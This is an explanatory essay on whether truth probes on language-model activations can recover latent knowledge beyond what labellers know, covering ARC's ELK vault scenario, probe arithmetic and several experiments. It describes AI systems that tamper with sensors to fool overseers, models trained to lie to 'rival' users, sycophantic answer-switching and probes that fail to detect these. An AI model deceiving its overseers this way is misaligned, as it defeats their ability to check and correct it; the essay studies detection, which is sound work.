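# What probe successes on current AI models show about superhuman latent knowledge

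## Probes, latent knowledge and two ways to answer a question

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property of a text from a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing that text. The property can be almost anything that people can label, such as a word's part of speech, the topic of a sentence, or whether a statement is true. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to 2015 studies of what word representations contained. Google now runs probes in user-facing versions of Gemini, its main language model, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

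A truth probe has a more ambitious purpose, which is to recover the right answer when a model outputs a falsehood. This might be possible because the model's activations sometimes distinguish the falsehood from the truth. Anyone can check the probe on ordinary facts with an encyclopedia, but checking is hard when the model has information that its checkers lack. Latent knowledge is information that a model has and can use but does not necessarily state. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report it when people cannot check the answer.

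### From activations to a score

A language model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, usually several thousand, called activations. To build a truth probe, a researcher picks one layer and one token position, runs a few hundred or a few thousand labelled statements through the model, and stores the list x that each statement produces there. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" (true) and "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false). In a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2, they read the activations at the closing full stop in the fifteenth layer.

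A linear probe turns the list into a single score by multiplying each number by a weight and adding a constant:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Training the probe sets the weights w and the constant b without changing the language model. The weights define a direction in activation space. Researchers call it a truth direction if true statements lie towards one end and false ones towards the other.

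Two common ways to find the weights are logistic regression and difference-in-means. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts w and b to make the labels as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Difference-in-means computes the weights directly by subtracting the mean activation of the false statements from that of the true ones, w = μ₁ − μ₀.

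The two can disagree, and a toy network with only two activations shows how. Suppose truth moves the first number alone, while some unrelated feature (say, whether the statement concerns Europe) moves both numbers together. Four statements might then look like this:

| Statement | Label | Activations | Difference-in-means score, w = (2, 0) | Logistic regression score, w = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
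| A | true | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| B | true | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| C | false | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| D | false | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), up to scale, because subtracting the second number cancels the unrelated feature. This direction classifies all four statements correctly. Difference-in-means gives (2, 0), which misclassifies B and C when the cut-off is zero. But adding (2, 0) turns a false statement into its true counterpart. For example, adding it to C gives A. So the direction that classifies best need not be the one along which the network stores the property. Marks and Tegmark make this argument for real models and support it by shifting LLaMA-2's activations along each probe's direction, to test whether the model would then treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The difference-in-means direction had the larger effect in seven-eighths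 of the conditions.

AUROC, the usual measure of a probe's quality, is the fraction of pairs of one true and one false statement in which the true one scores higher. On the same four statements, difference-in-means scores A above both C and D, and B above D but below C. It ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Logistic regression ranks all four correctly and has an AUROC of 1. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means that the probe ranks the statements backwards. AUROC doesn't use a cut-off, which is why difference-in-means can score 0.75 here even though a cut-off at zero gets only half the statements right.

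Two cautions from Belinkov's review apply to any such number. The first is that a flexible enough classifier can memorise its training labels, and then its success reflects the probe more than the model. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control: assign labels at random, train the probe again, and subtract the second result from the first. Linear probes do well on this test and more complex ones often do badly, which is one reason most work on truth uses linear probes. The second caution, which is harder to deal with, is that a high score shows that the activations contain the information but not that the model uses it. In one set of experiments that Belinkov discusses, probes recovered a linguistic property from models that did not need it for their training task.

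### The vault and the reporter

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation founded by Paul Christiano, set out the elicitation problem in December 2021 in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The paper begins with a diamond in a vault. The building has too many sensors and actuators for a person to operate, so an AI system operates them. Its core is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage they would approve.

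Many of these action sequences are too intricate for anyone to follow, so people have to judge them by the footage. They would approve a plan that ends with a convincing fake on the pedestal, or with a doctored camera feed, as readily as a plan that keeps the diamond safe. But the predictor could hardly have forecast what a doctored camera would show without working out, somewhere in its computation, that someone would doctor it, so it already contains the information the owners need.

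The obvious remedy is to train a reporter, a second output attached to the predictor's internal computation, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply training answers only where they are confident of them. They might label scenes in which a weak AI runs the vault and tampers clumsily, and hope that the reporter keeps answering truthfully in scenes no person could follow.

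Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. To define them precisely, they suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The human's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what occupies each point in space.

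The direct translator finds the diamond among the predictor's points and outputs the human value that matches. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions alone, and outputs that. It doesn't use the predictor's representation of where the diamond is.

An appendix applies the contrast to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The humans see only the total counts of live cells in large blocks, and infer from them "objects" that drift about. When someone asks whether an object is at a certain place, the direct translator looks up the object's cell pattern and adds up the probabilities of all histories that contain it. The human simulator computes the block counts, runs the human inference on them, and adds up the probability that a person would assign to the object being there.

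In training scenes that people understand, a person's conclusion matches what happened, so the two reporters give the same answers and incur the same loss. Their answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool the labeller, and in those cases the labels are wrong or missing.

Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator over the direct translator, because only the simulator reproduces them. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language account of the problem, explains that a single wrong label rules out "tell the truth" as the rule behind the examples, while "tell the questioner what the questioner believes" still fits them all. Christiano and colleagues worry less about such mistakes. They expect that using a loss which punishes only unambiguous errors, or rechecking surprising data points, could keep the damage small. They are more troubled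 that the simulator and the translator fit the data equally well even when every label is correct, and they found a counterexample to every remedy they tried.

They acknowledge that real networks are not tidy Bayes nets. But they argue that a training method meant to be safe in the worst case should not fail in such a simple case, and that messier predictors would probably make honest reporting harder.

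A truth probe is about the smallest reporter anyone could build. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes the ELK problem as finding patterns in a model's activations that keep pointing to the truth when nobody can trust its output. A linear probe could still report what people believe instead of what is true, even though a single weighted sum cannot simulate a person's reasoning. A model that has learned to predict human writing probably already estimates what people believe in order to make its predictions, and a probe could read that estimate as easily as it reads anything else. Christiano and colleagues consider this possibility in an appendix, where they note that the predictor already needs a good model of human behaviour and that a reporter could reuse it.

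### What "knows" means here

ARC offers no formal definition of knowledge, and Christiano and colleagues rely on informal signs. The most useful signs are that some feature of the model's computation correlates robustly with the fact in question, and that this correlation is part of why the model does well at its task. The predictor shows both signs, since it uses information about the tampering to predict the footage correctly. From here on, a model "knows" an answer if it has the information and can use it.

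Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a similar idea to measure knowledge. For each question, they paired every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and calculated the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranked the correct answer higher, much as AUROC does. They compared scores based on the model's output probabilities with scores from a linear probe on its hidden states. Across about 1,700 questions about things like spouses and record labels, and three open models from 2023 and 2024, measured knowledge was on average 40% higher in relative terms with the probe. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

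That is good evidence that models can hold more information than they state, but it is limited in two ways. The measure counts whatever a probe can extract, whether or not the model uses it, so it is less demanding than ARC's criteria. The answers also came from Wikidata, a public database, so people already knew all of them.

Whether any of this amounts to belief is a separate dispute. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes that an internal representation should count as a belief only if it is accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and actually used by the model. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, find that it is useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs. The operational sense of "knows" does not depend on how this dispute is resolved.

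### Whose view a label records

"Human judgment" can mean what most people believe, what the person labelling the data believes, or what the best experts believe. The table gives an example of each way these can differ from one another and from the truth.

| Question | Most people | Labeller | Best experts | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does breaking a mirror bring bad luck? (in a superstitious society) | yes | no | no | no |
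| Is this program secure? (it has a flaw only a specialist would spot) | no view | yes | no | no |
| Does bad air cause influenza? (in a society that holds the miasma theory) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Is the diamond on the pedestal? (after undetectable tampering) | yes | yes | yes | no |

A supervised probe is trained on the labeller's column. Most truth probes have been trained on questions like whether Paris is in France, where all four columns match. Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose simple, uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that their data cannot separate "true" from "widely believed" or "believed by educated people". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) raises the same reservation and suggests that such probes capture the overlap between accepted belief and fact.

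The last two rows of the table look alike but pose different problems. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is concerned with what it calls "straightforward" questions, whose right answer is unambiguous and known to the model. The question about the diamond qualifies because the owner knows what it would mean for the diamond to be gone, but cannot see that it is. Many questions about miasma don't qualify, because the concept is too muddled for them to have a clear answer. Christiano and colleagues would not count a wrong answer about miasma as a convincing failure.

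The model's own judgment doesn't belong in any of the four columns, because the model can be wrong. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), probes trained on separate true-or-false datasets seemed to follow what the model judged correct, even where it was mistaken, and their outputs predicted whether it would retract an answer. A direct translator would also report what the model takes to be true, so its answers are useful only to the extent that the model is right.

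Probes for latent knowledge matter most when the model is right and the labeller is wrong, but today's probes get their scores mostly from cases where the two agree. What can we learn from those scores about a model that knows more than its labellers?

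## Why matching labels cannot show what a probe tracks

Suppose a probe sorts ten thousand statements into true and false without error, and nobody disputes which are true. The probe could be a truth-tracker, the linear counterpart of ARC's direct translator, or a labeller-tracker, the linear counterpart of ARC's human simulator. The perfect score doesn't show which it is.

1. Fitting a probe uses the activations for a set of statements and a label for each statement, and nothing else.
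2. On every training statement, the labels "true" and "believed by the labeller" are the same.
3. So a researcher who wants a truth-tracker and a researcher who wants a labeller-tracker run the same calculation on the same numbers and get the same probe.
4. On held-out statements of the same kind the two labels also match, so the probe gets the same score against either.
5. On a question where the labeller is wrong and the model knows better, a truth-tracker and a labeller-tracker give opposite answers.
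6. Therefore neither the fit nor the held-out score shows which answer the probe would give to such a question.

Step 3 is only arithmetic. The loss in logistic regression depends on the labels only through the numbers y, so two labellings with identical numbers give the same loss for every choice of weights. Difference-in-means uses the labels only to sort the statements into two groups, and both labellings give the same groups.

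Premise 2 is the substantive assumption. It holds, or nearly holds, whenever researchers pick statements that nobody would dispute, which is the sensible way to get clean labels. Two candidate labels are aliased if they are identical on all the data a probe was fitted to. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this complete agreement perfect aliasing and points out that the calculation can still have a unique solution. The data can then fully determine the probe's parameters without determining what its score means on other data.

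### Agreement and divergence

Whether a question can help depends on what the labeller believes and what the model knows. There are four cases to consider.

| Case | Example | Label | Truth-tracker | Labeller-tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Is Paris in France? | yes | yes | yes |
| Labeller wrong, model right | Is 91 a prime number? (a hasty labeller misses 7 × 13) | yes | no | yes |
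| Labeller undecided, model right | Can this 5,000-line program leak a password? (it can) | none | yes | no view |
| Model ignorant | Does the labeller own a bicycle? (yes) | yes | a guess | a guess |

Questions like the one about Paris are agreement questions, because the label matches what the model knows. The questions about 91 and the program are divergence questions, because the model knows the answer and people are wrong or undecided. The model has no knowledge to elicit on the bicycle question, so it is neither kind, and failing on it is not a flaw in a probe.

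Divergence questions are the reason to want a truth probe, but the labeller either is undecided about them, so they stay out of the training data, or labels them wrongly.

### A thousand questions, twenty mistakes

Suppose a test set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The model knows the right answer to all of them, but the labeller unknowingly got 20 wrong. Measured against these labels, a probe that perfectly tracks the truth scores 98%, while a probe that perfectly tracks the labeller's answers scores 100%. Anyone comparing the two would keep the second probe and attribute the first one's 20 misses to noise.

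Those 20 questions have a disproportionate effect on training, because logistic regression heavily penalises confident predictions that disagree with the labels. Suppose each probe gives a probability of 0.99 to its preferred answer. The loss is then −log 0.99, or about 0.01, on each question where the probe matches the label, and −log 0.01, or about 4.6, on each question where it doesn't. Averaged over the thousand questions, the loss is 0.010 for the labeller-tracker and 0.102 for the truth-tracker. If the probe can represent the labeller's mistakes, training will push it to do so.

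A careful researcher who found the 20 questions would remove them. Both probes would then score 100% on the remaining 980, each with a loss of 0.010. Cleaning the data takes away the reason to prefer the labeller-tracker but gives no reason to prefer the truth-tracker.

A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Multiplying the odds held before the observation by this ratio gives the odds to hold after it. A perfect truth-tracker and a perfect labeller-tracker are both certain to get all 980 agreement questions right, so the ratio is 1. A researcher who began at even odds is still at even odds, and another ten thousand agreement questions wouldn't change that.

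Real probes are imperfect, so the ratio will be near 1 instead of exactly 1. A model might represent facts slightly more sharply than opinions, or the reverse, and then one kind of probe would make slightly fewer errors. But unless we know which kind, a score of 97% instead of 95% doesn't help us choose between the hypotheses.

A question the labeller got wrong gives far more evidence about what a probe tracks, provided someone has checked the true answer. Suppose a probe departs from whatever it tracks 5% of the time. On such a question, a probe that tracks the truth gives the true answer with probability 0.95, and one that tracks the labeller does so with probability 0.05. One true answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of 19 in favour of truth-tracking, and two have a ratio of 361 if the errors are independent.

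Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a formal version of the argument that applies to AI systems trained on feedback. In their model, an evaluator, who may be a person, rewards answers that match the evaluator's own best guess. An "evaluation simulator" outputs this best guess instead of its own. In their example, a system is trained to predict whether code is correct, using a human engineer's labels. Even if the engineer labels every training snippet correctly, the system might learn to predict either correctness or the engineer's verdict. Both are optimal until the system meets code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to see.

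They prove two results, one for the thousand questions with the mistakes and one for the questions without them. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training, and those mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every system that performs optimally under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable systems may produce an evaluation simulator.

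Both results need care when applied to probes. A linear probe is far from an optimal system. Twenty scattered mistakes may not match any direction in the activations, and then the probe can't copy them, however much the loss rewards copying. The theorem about perfect labels shows only that training may go wrong, and it assumes that the training method has no preference among systems that do equally well. Fitting a linear probe does have preferences, since it can only find linear readouts and the usual penalty on large weights favours some of these over others. The theorem doesn't establish whether those preferences favour truth.

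### A game with a secret bit

Jayabahu built a setting in which the experimenter has both labels for every example and can see what an aliased probe does when the labels differ. A language model's instructions include a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers with one of two letters, and the prompt randomly reassigns the letters to 0 and 1 on every trial so that a preference for one letter can't be mistaken for knowledge of the bit.

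On ally trials the true bit and the answer the task prescribes are always equal. A truth probe fitted only on these trials is therefore also a probe for the prescribed answer. On rival trials one label is always the opposite of the other, and this ties their AUROCs together. Take a rival trial with bit 1 and a rival trial with bit 0. If the probe scores the bit-1 trial higher, the pair counts as a success for truth and a failure for the prescribed answer. If it scores the bit-0 trial higher, the reverse holds, and a tie counts as half a success for each. So the two AUROCs add up to exactly 1:

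AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

This follows from the labels alone and would hold for any model.

The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, trained by reinforcement learning to play the game until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the last layer, the truth probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials over three separately trained copies of the model. By the identity, the same probe has an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. When Jayabahu fitted a probe on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, its AUROC on the same rival activations was 1.000 for all three copies. The first probe's low AUROC therefore does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

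Ally-fitted probes ranked rival trials correctly in some cases and backwards in others, so the labels can't explain which way such a probe goes. In earlier layers of these models, the probes ranked the rival trials correctly. In the copy with the most detailed record, the AUROC had dropped to 0.354 by layer 26 of 42 and to 0.008 one layer later. Two other models, a Llama and a Mistral, had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. Their ally-fitted probes still ranked rival trials mostly correctly at the last layer, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

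Another comparison bears on premise 4, which concerns held-out data. Jayabahu took Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, without any game training, and instructed it to deceive rivals, using 15 different wordings. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials under a reference wording and froze it, then fitted a new probe for each of the other 14 wordings on that wording's own ally trials. Under the most insistent wording, which demanded a lie on every rival request, the frozen and refitted probes both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the same rival trials, where the labels no longer matched, the frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080, so the two probes gave nearly opposite answers despite their identical validation scores.

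Across all 14 wordings, the refitted probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 and the frozen probe from 0.875 to 1.000. Freezing a probe isn't always safer, though. When frozen probes from this game were applied to a version where the model had to work out the bit for itself, they fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on that version reached 1.000.

The experiment has several limits:

- **The prompt states the bit.** A probe that recovers it may be reading a copy of the input that survives to the last layer. In the version where the model had to infer the bit, by comparing the lengths of two queues, a probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. That is evidence against simple copying, but no model lied reliably in that version.
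- **The comparison isn't like for like.** Fitting on both kinds of trial used about 700 examples against about 350 for ally trials alone. Without a run at equal numbers, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.
- **Readable does not mean used.** Adding the better probe's direction to Gemma's activations, at strengths up to 1.35 times their typical size, made at most 2 of 1,000 rival answers truthful.

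The game is an analogy for human belief. Ally trials correspond to agreement questions, rival trials to divergence questions, and the prescribed answer to the labeller's belief. The same algebra applies, except that people are wrong about only some questions, whereas the prescribed answer is the opposite of the truth on every rival trial. But the prescribed answer was also what the model was about to output, and the probes read the position immediately before that output, where one would expect a strong signal for it. The signal for a labeller's opinion may be weaker when a model reads a plain statement. Jayabahu's remedy can't be transferred to human belief, because it needs correct labels for the rival trials, and the equivalent would be correct labels for questions that people get wrong. Mallen and colleagues encountered the same ambiguity with models that they had fine-tuned to make errors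 whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt.

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), data on which the candidates differ also changed the verdict. Researchers implanted false facts in models, and standard truth probes tended to class these falsehoods with true statements. But when the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one model and trained probes specifically to tell them apart, the probes picked out most of the false ones. The standard probes alone would have given good reason to think that the model represented implanted falsehoods and true statements alike.

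### What decides when the labels do not

A truth probe's answers to agreement questions are no evidence about whether it tracks the truth or human belief. To predict what it will do on a divergence question, we also need a premise about what the model represents and what the fitting procedure tends to pick up.

Any finite set of examples fits endlessly many rules, so a probe could in principle be tracking "true, except in statements about volcanoes". That possibility isn't a concern, since a model has no reason to represent such a property. But a model that predicts human writing probably already represents what the labeller believes, so the hypothesis that the probe tracks this belief deserves some prior probability. Other hypotheses can deserve it too. *Probing the Probes* (2025) finds that linear probes for a concept often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely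 accompany it.

How might a linear probe come down on one side? Consider a toy network with two activations. The first is +a when the statement is true and −a when it is false. The second is +c when the labeller believes the statement and −c when the labeller doesn't. On agreement questions, true statements sit at (a, c) and false ones at (−a, −c). Difference-in-means gives the weights (2a, 2c). Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights points the same way, because all the training data lie on that one line. Now take a true statement that the labeller rejects. Its activations are (a, −c), and its score is

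2a × a + 2c × (−c) = 2(a² − c²)

With a = 3 and c = 2, the score is 10 and the probe gives the true answer. With a = 2 and c = 3, the score is −10 and the probe gives the labeller's answer. Both versions classify every agreement question perfectly. In both, the probe adds the truth signal and the labeller signal rather than tracking only one, so the larger signal determines its answer when they conflict. Real activations are noisy, so the weights that logistic regression learns also depend on how reliable each signal is.

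Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, derives and tests a formula of the same form for another pair of aliased properties, whether an answer is correct and whether the model judges it correct. Lu sampled eight answers to each of several thousand questions about mathematics and film actors from four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Where a model had produced both correct and incorrect answers, Lu selected one of each, asked the model whether each was right, and kept only the cases where it replied confidently. This yields two kinds of conflict, correct answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses.

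Lu then fitted difference-in-means probes in one subject, using correctness as the only label, and applied them to the conflicts in the other. In all eight combinations of model and direction of transfer, the probes tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected correct ones, with AUROCs for that ordering from 0.567 to 0.874. Transfer to a new subject, which many researchers treat as a sign that a probe has found truth itself, did not prevent this. The cases were picked for confident judgements and mixed results, so they don't show how common such conflicts are in ordinary use.

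This result is compatible with successful elicitation, since a direct translator would pass on the model's mistakes too, but it can't show whether the probe tracks the model's opinion or its estimate of the marker's opinion. A model that judges its own wrong answer to be right presumably also expects a competent marker to accept it, so the two agree in Lu's conflicts.

For reporters more complex than a linear probe, the corresponding question is whether a human simulator or a direct translator is simpler to learn, and Christiano has since treated this as the core question. Christiano and colleagues first give a reason for optimism. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator only has to identify how each human concept is represented in the AI's model, so a penalty on complexity should favour translation. Their counterexample is an AI whose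 model of the world keeps growing. If it describes a room in terms of molecules, then atoms, then fields, translating its description into "how many people are here" takes more and more work, but simulating a person takes the same amount, so the simulator eventually becomes simpler than the translator.

Penalising computation time instead gives the translator a better chance, because it can reuse inferences the AI has already made. The penalty fails if the training questions are easy enough for a simulated person to answer quickly. Christiano and colleagues think a cleverly chosen dataset might still make this approach work, but they leave the question open.

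Some direct evidence suggests that current models represent truth separately from at least one kind of human belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) paired false statements that a historical figure would have accepted with false statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. For Darwin, one of the accepted falsehoods was that a luminiferous aether transmits light. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the direction separating the accepted falsehoods from the rejected ones was almost at right angles to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). So the truth probe wasn't simply tracking what the character would have endorsed.

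This rules out one version of the worry, in which a truth probe picks up whatever some person in the context would believe. It doesn't rule out the version that matters for a model that knows more than its labellers, in which the probe picks up what those labellers would believe. Sturgeon and colleagues sorted their statements by what is accepted as true today and trained the truth probe on modern facts. In their data, Darwin's beliefs differ from the truth, but those of a well-informed labeller in 2026 do not.

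## Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements

Most of the best-known successes of truth probes come from agreement questions, where a probe that tracks truth and one that tracks the labeller's beliefs give the same answers. These experiments are still useful for testing whether a probe tracks either one, since it could instead separate true statements from false ones by how probable the wording is or whether two names often occur together. Researchers have spent three years trying to rule out such explanations, with partial success.

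### Cities, numbers and Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark built each of their main datasets from a single template, so that little varied except the truth of the statement. One template places a city in a country, another compares two numbers, and a third gives the meaning of a Spanish word. Probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations as true or false with at least 95% accuracy. The two datasets have almost no vocabulary in common, so the probes can't have been relying on something specific to numbers.

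A probe that tracks truth would transfer in this way, but so would one that tracks what the labeller believes, because anyone who can count and look up Spanish words would believe the true statements in both sets and reject the false ones.

In their interventions on LLaMA-2, Marks and Tegmark gave the model a list of statements, each followed by the verdict TRUE or FALSE, and ended the list with a statement that had no verdict yet. While the model processed that last statement, they added the probe's direction to its activations. To measure the effect on false statements they used

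effect = (D\* − D₋) / (D₊ − D₋)

where D is the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. D₋ and D₊ are its averages for false and true statements when nobody intervenes, and D\* is the average for false statements after the intervention. An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-in-means direction from city statements and their negations had an effect of 0.85. For the opposite change, from true to false, the effect was 0.95.

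So the model uses information along this direction when it produces verdicts, which partly addresses Belinkov's caution that a model may hold information it doesn't use. But the direction may represent what well-informed people accept rather than what is true. The verdicts in the prompt are the ones such people would write, so a model that continues the list by predicting their verdicts would also respond to a direction of that kind.

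### Likely text

Language models learn by predicting the next token, so they represent how expected each token is. A probe that separates simple true statements from false ones may therefore be detecting likelihood rather than truth. The correlation between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text was 0.85 across the city statements and 0.95 across the translations, so a probe that detected only likely text would also separate true from false statements very well on either dataset.

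Adding "not" reverses the relation between probability and truth. The model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. The correlation was −0.63 for the negated city statements and −0.89 for the negated translations. As a more direct control, Marks and Tegmark took 10,000 pieces of text that state no fact, each ending in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely, and trained probes to tell the two endings apart. These probes could not reliably classify statements as true or false.

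The intervention results depended on how the direction was computed. In LLaMA-2-13B, the logistic regression direction from the likely-text data had almost no effect on verdicts (0.05 and 0.06 for the two changes). The difference-in-means direction from the same data had effects of 0.68 and 0.59, compared with 0.85 and 0.95 for the direction from city statements and their negations. Marks and Tegmark describe the likelihood probes' effects as much smaller than those of the truth probes, which is accurate for logistic regression but overstates the gap for difference-in-means. Some of a truth direction's influence on verdicts may therefore come from likelihood. Sturgeon and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own truth probes, which may track coherence or likelihood when the falsehoods sound plausible.

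### The word "not"

An earlier kind of probe had also done poorly on negated statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's probe, a small neural network, and applied it to a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA. They trained the probe on several topics and tested it on a topic it had not seen. At the model's last layer, it was right 82.6% of the time on scientific facts but only 40.8% of the time on negated versions of them, which is worse than guessing. After they added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose to 52.6% at the last layer and 60.1% at the best of the three layers they tried.

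A probe that tracked either the truth or the labeller's beliefs would not fail like this, since someone who believes that the earth orbits the sun also rejects the statement that it doesn't. The probe must have been tracking something else that correlated with truth in its training data. Marks and Tegmark suggest it could be a feature for close association, such as the one between Paris and France.

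Here is how that would work in a toy network with one activation for truth and a larger one for association:

| Statement | Label | Activations (truth, association) | Score, fitted on the first two rows | Score, fitted on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | false | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | true | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
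| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

Difference-in-means on the first two statements gives the weights (2, 4). Association dominates the resulting score, so the probe misclassifies both negated statements. Fitting on all four gives (2, 0), because association is positive for one true statement and one false one and so cancels out of the difference.

The network could also have a third activation that represents what the labeller believes. It would be positive for both true statements and negative for both false ones, whether or not they contain "not". Training on negated statements therefore stops the probe from relying on association but does not reduce its reliance on the labeller's belief.

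Later work has reduced the negation problem. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) presents a classifier that accounts for negation and classifies simple statements as true or false with 94% accuracy. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Yuntai Bao and colleagues attribute the problem more to the models than to the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements in each of six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, a low bar. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, the probes failed in all six topics. With Llama-3.1, they succeeded in four topics at 8 billion parameters, five at 70 billion, and all six with the instruction-tuned 70-billion version.

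They also checked that the probes weren't creating the distinction between true and false statements themselves. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama with random weights, the probes had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals. With the trained weights, the AUROC was 1.0.

The trend with capability is encouraging for probing stronger models. But we would expect the same trend from a probe that tracks what labellers believe rather than what is true, because a model that handles "not" better should also represent more consistently what people believe about negated statements.

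### From statements to exam questions

Bao's team then tested whether probes trained on simple statements transferred to question answering, using Llama-3.1-8B. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, some at professional level, and TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, for which they sampled 20 answers per question from the model. The probes transferred to both. On MMLU, they generally had higher AUROCs than probes trained on MMLU questions. Including wrong worked examples in the prompt made almost no difference.

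They also used a probe to filter the model's TriviaQA answers. Of the sampled answers, 55.3% were right. The probe kept 80.3% of the sampled answers, and 64.1% of those were right. It therefore removed about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones, which is useful but far from the near-perfect scores on simple statements.

The transfer to MMLU is some evidence that the probe isn't tracking what a typical person believes. Most people have no view on a question about professional law, so a probe that tracked their beliefs should do badly there. The result isn't evidence against a probe that tracks what a textbook would say, which should do as well as one that tracks the truth, because the answer key comes from the same body of knowledge.

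### One truth direction or several

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well a single direction in a model's activations separates true from false statements of different kinds. They worked mainly with the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 and used five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A linear probe trained on any one kind had an AUROC above 0.95 on that kind and transferred well to the others.

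The fictional statements include "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which is literally false because Frodo never existed. A probe that transfers from physics to Tolkien seems to track something like "correct by the standard that applies here". It could still be tracking truth, if we read the sentence as shorthand for a claim about the novel, but it could also be tracking what a competent grader would accept.

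The probes failed on sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user against its own earlier answer. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions from MMLU without any context, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. They paired cases in which the model switched to the user's answer with cases in which it kept its own. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 at distinguishing these cases.

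A probe that tracked the user's belief should score the switched answer as true, while one that tracked truth should score it as false if the model believed its first answer. The observed result is close to chance and fits neither. The model may also have changed its mind in some of these cases, since the opinion of someone with a doctorate in the subject is evidence. In those cases, the new answer would not be a lie.

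A second test reversed the usual labels. The prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so true statements violated what the user expected, and Ying and colleagues counted them as lies. Against these labels, a probe for literal truth should have an AUROC near 0, and a probe for what the user expects should have one near 1. The probes again scored about 0.55.

Yet one probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best specialised probe. So the activations contain a general direction, but training on ordinary facts does not find it. Finding it required labels for the cases of conflict, as in Jayabahu's game. Ying and colleagues got these labels by comparing each answer with the model's earlier one.

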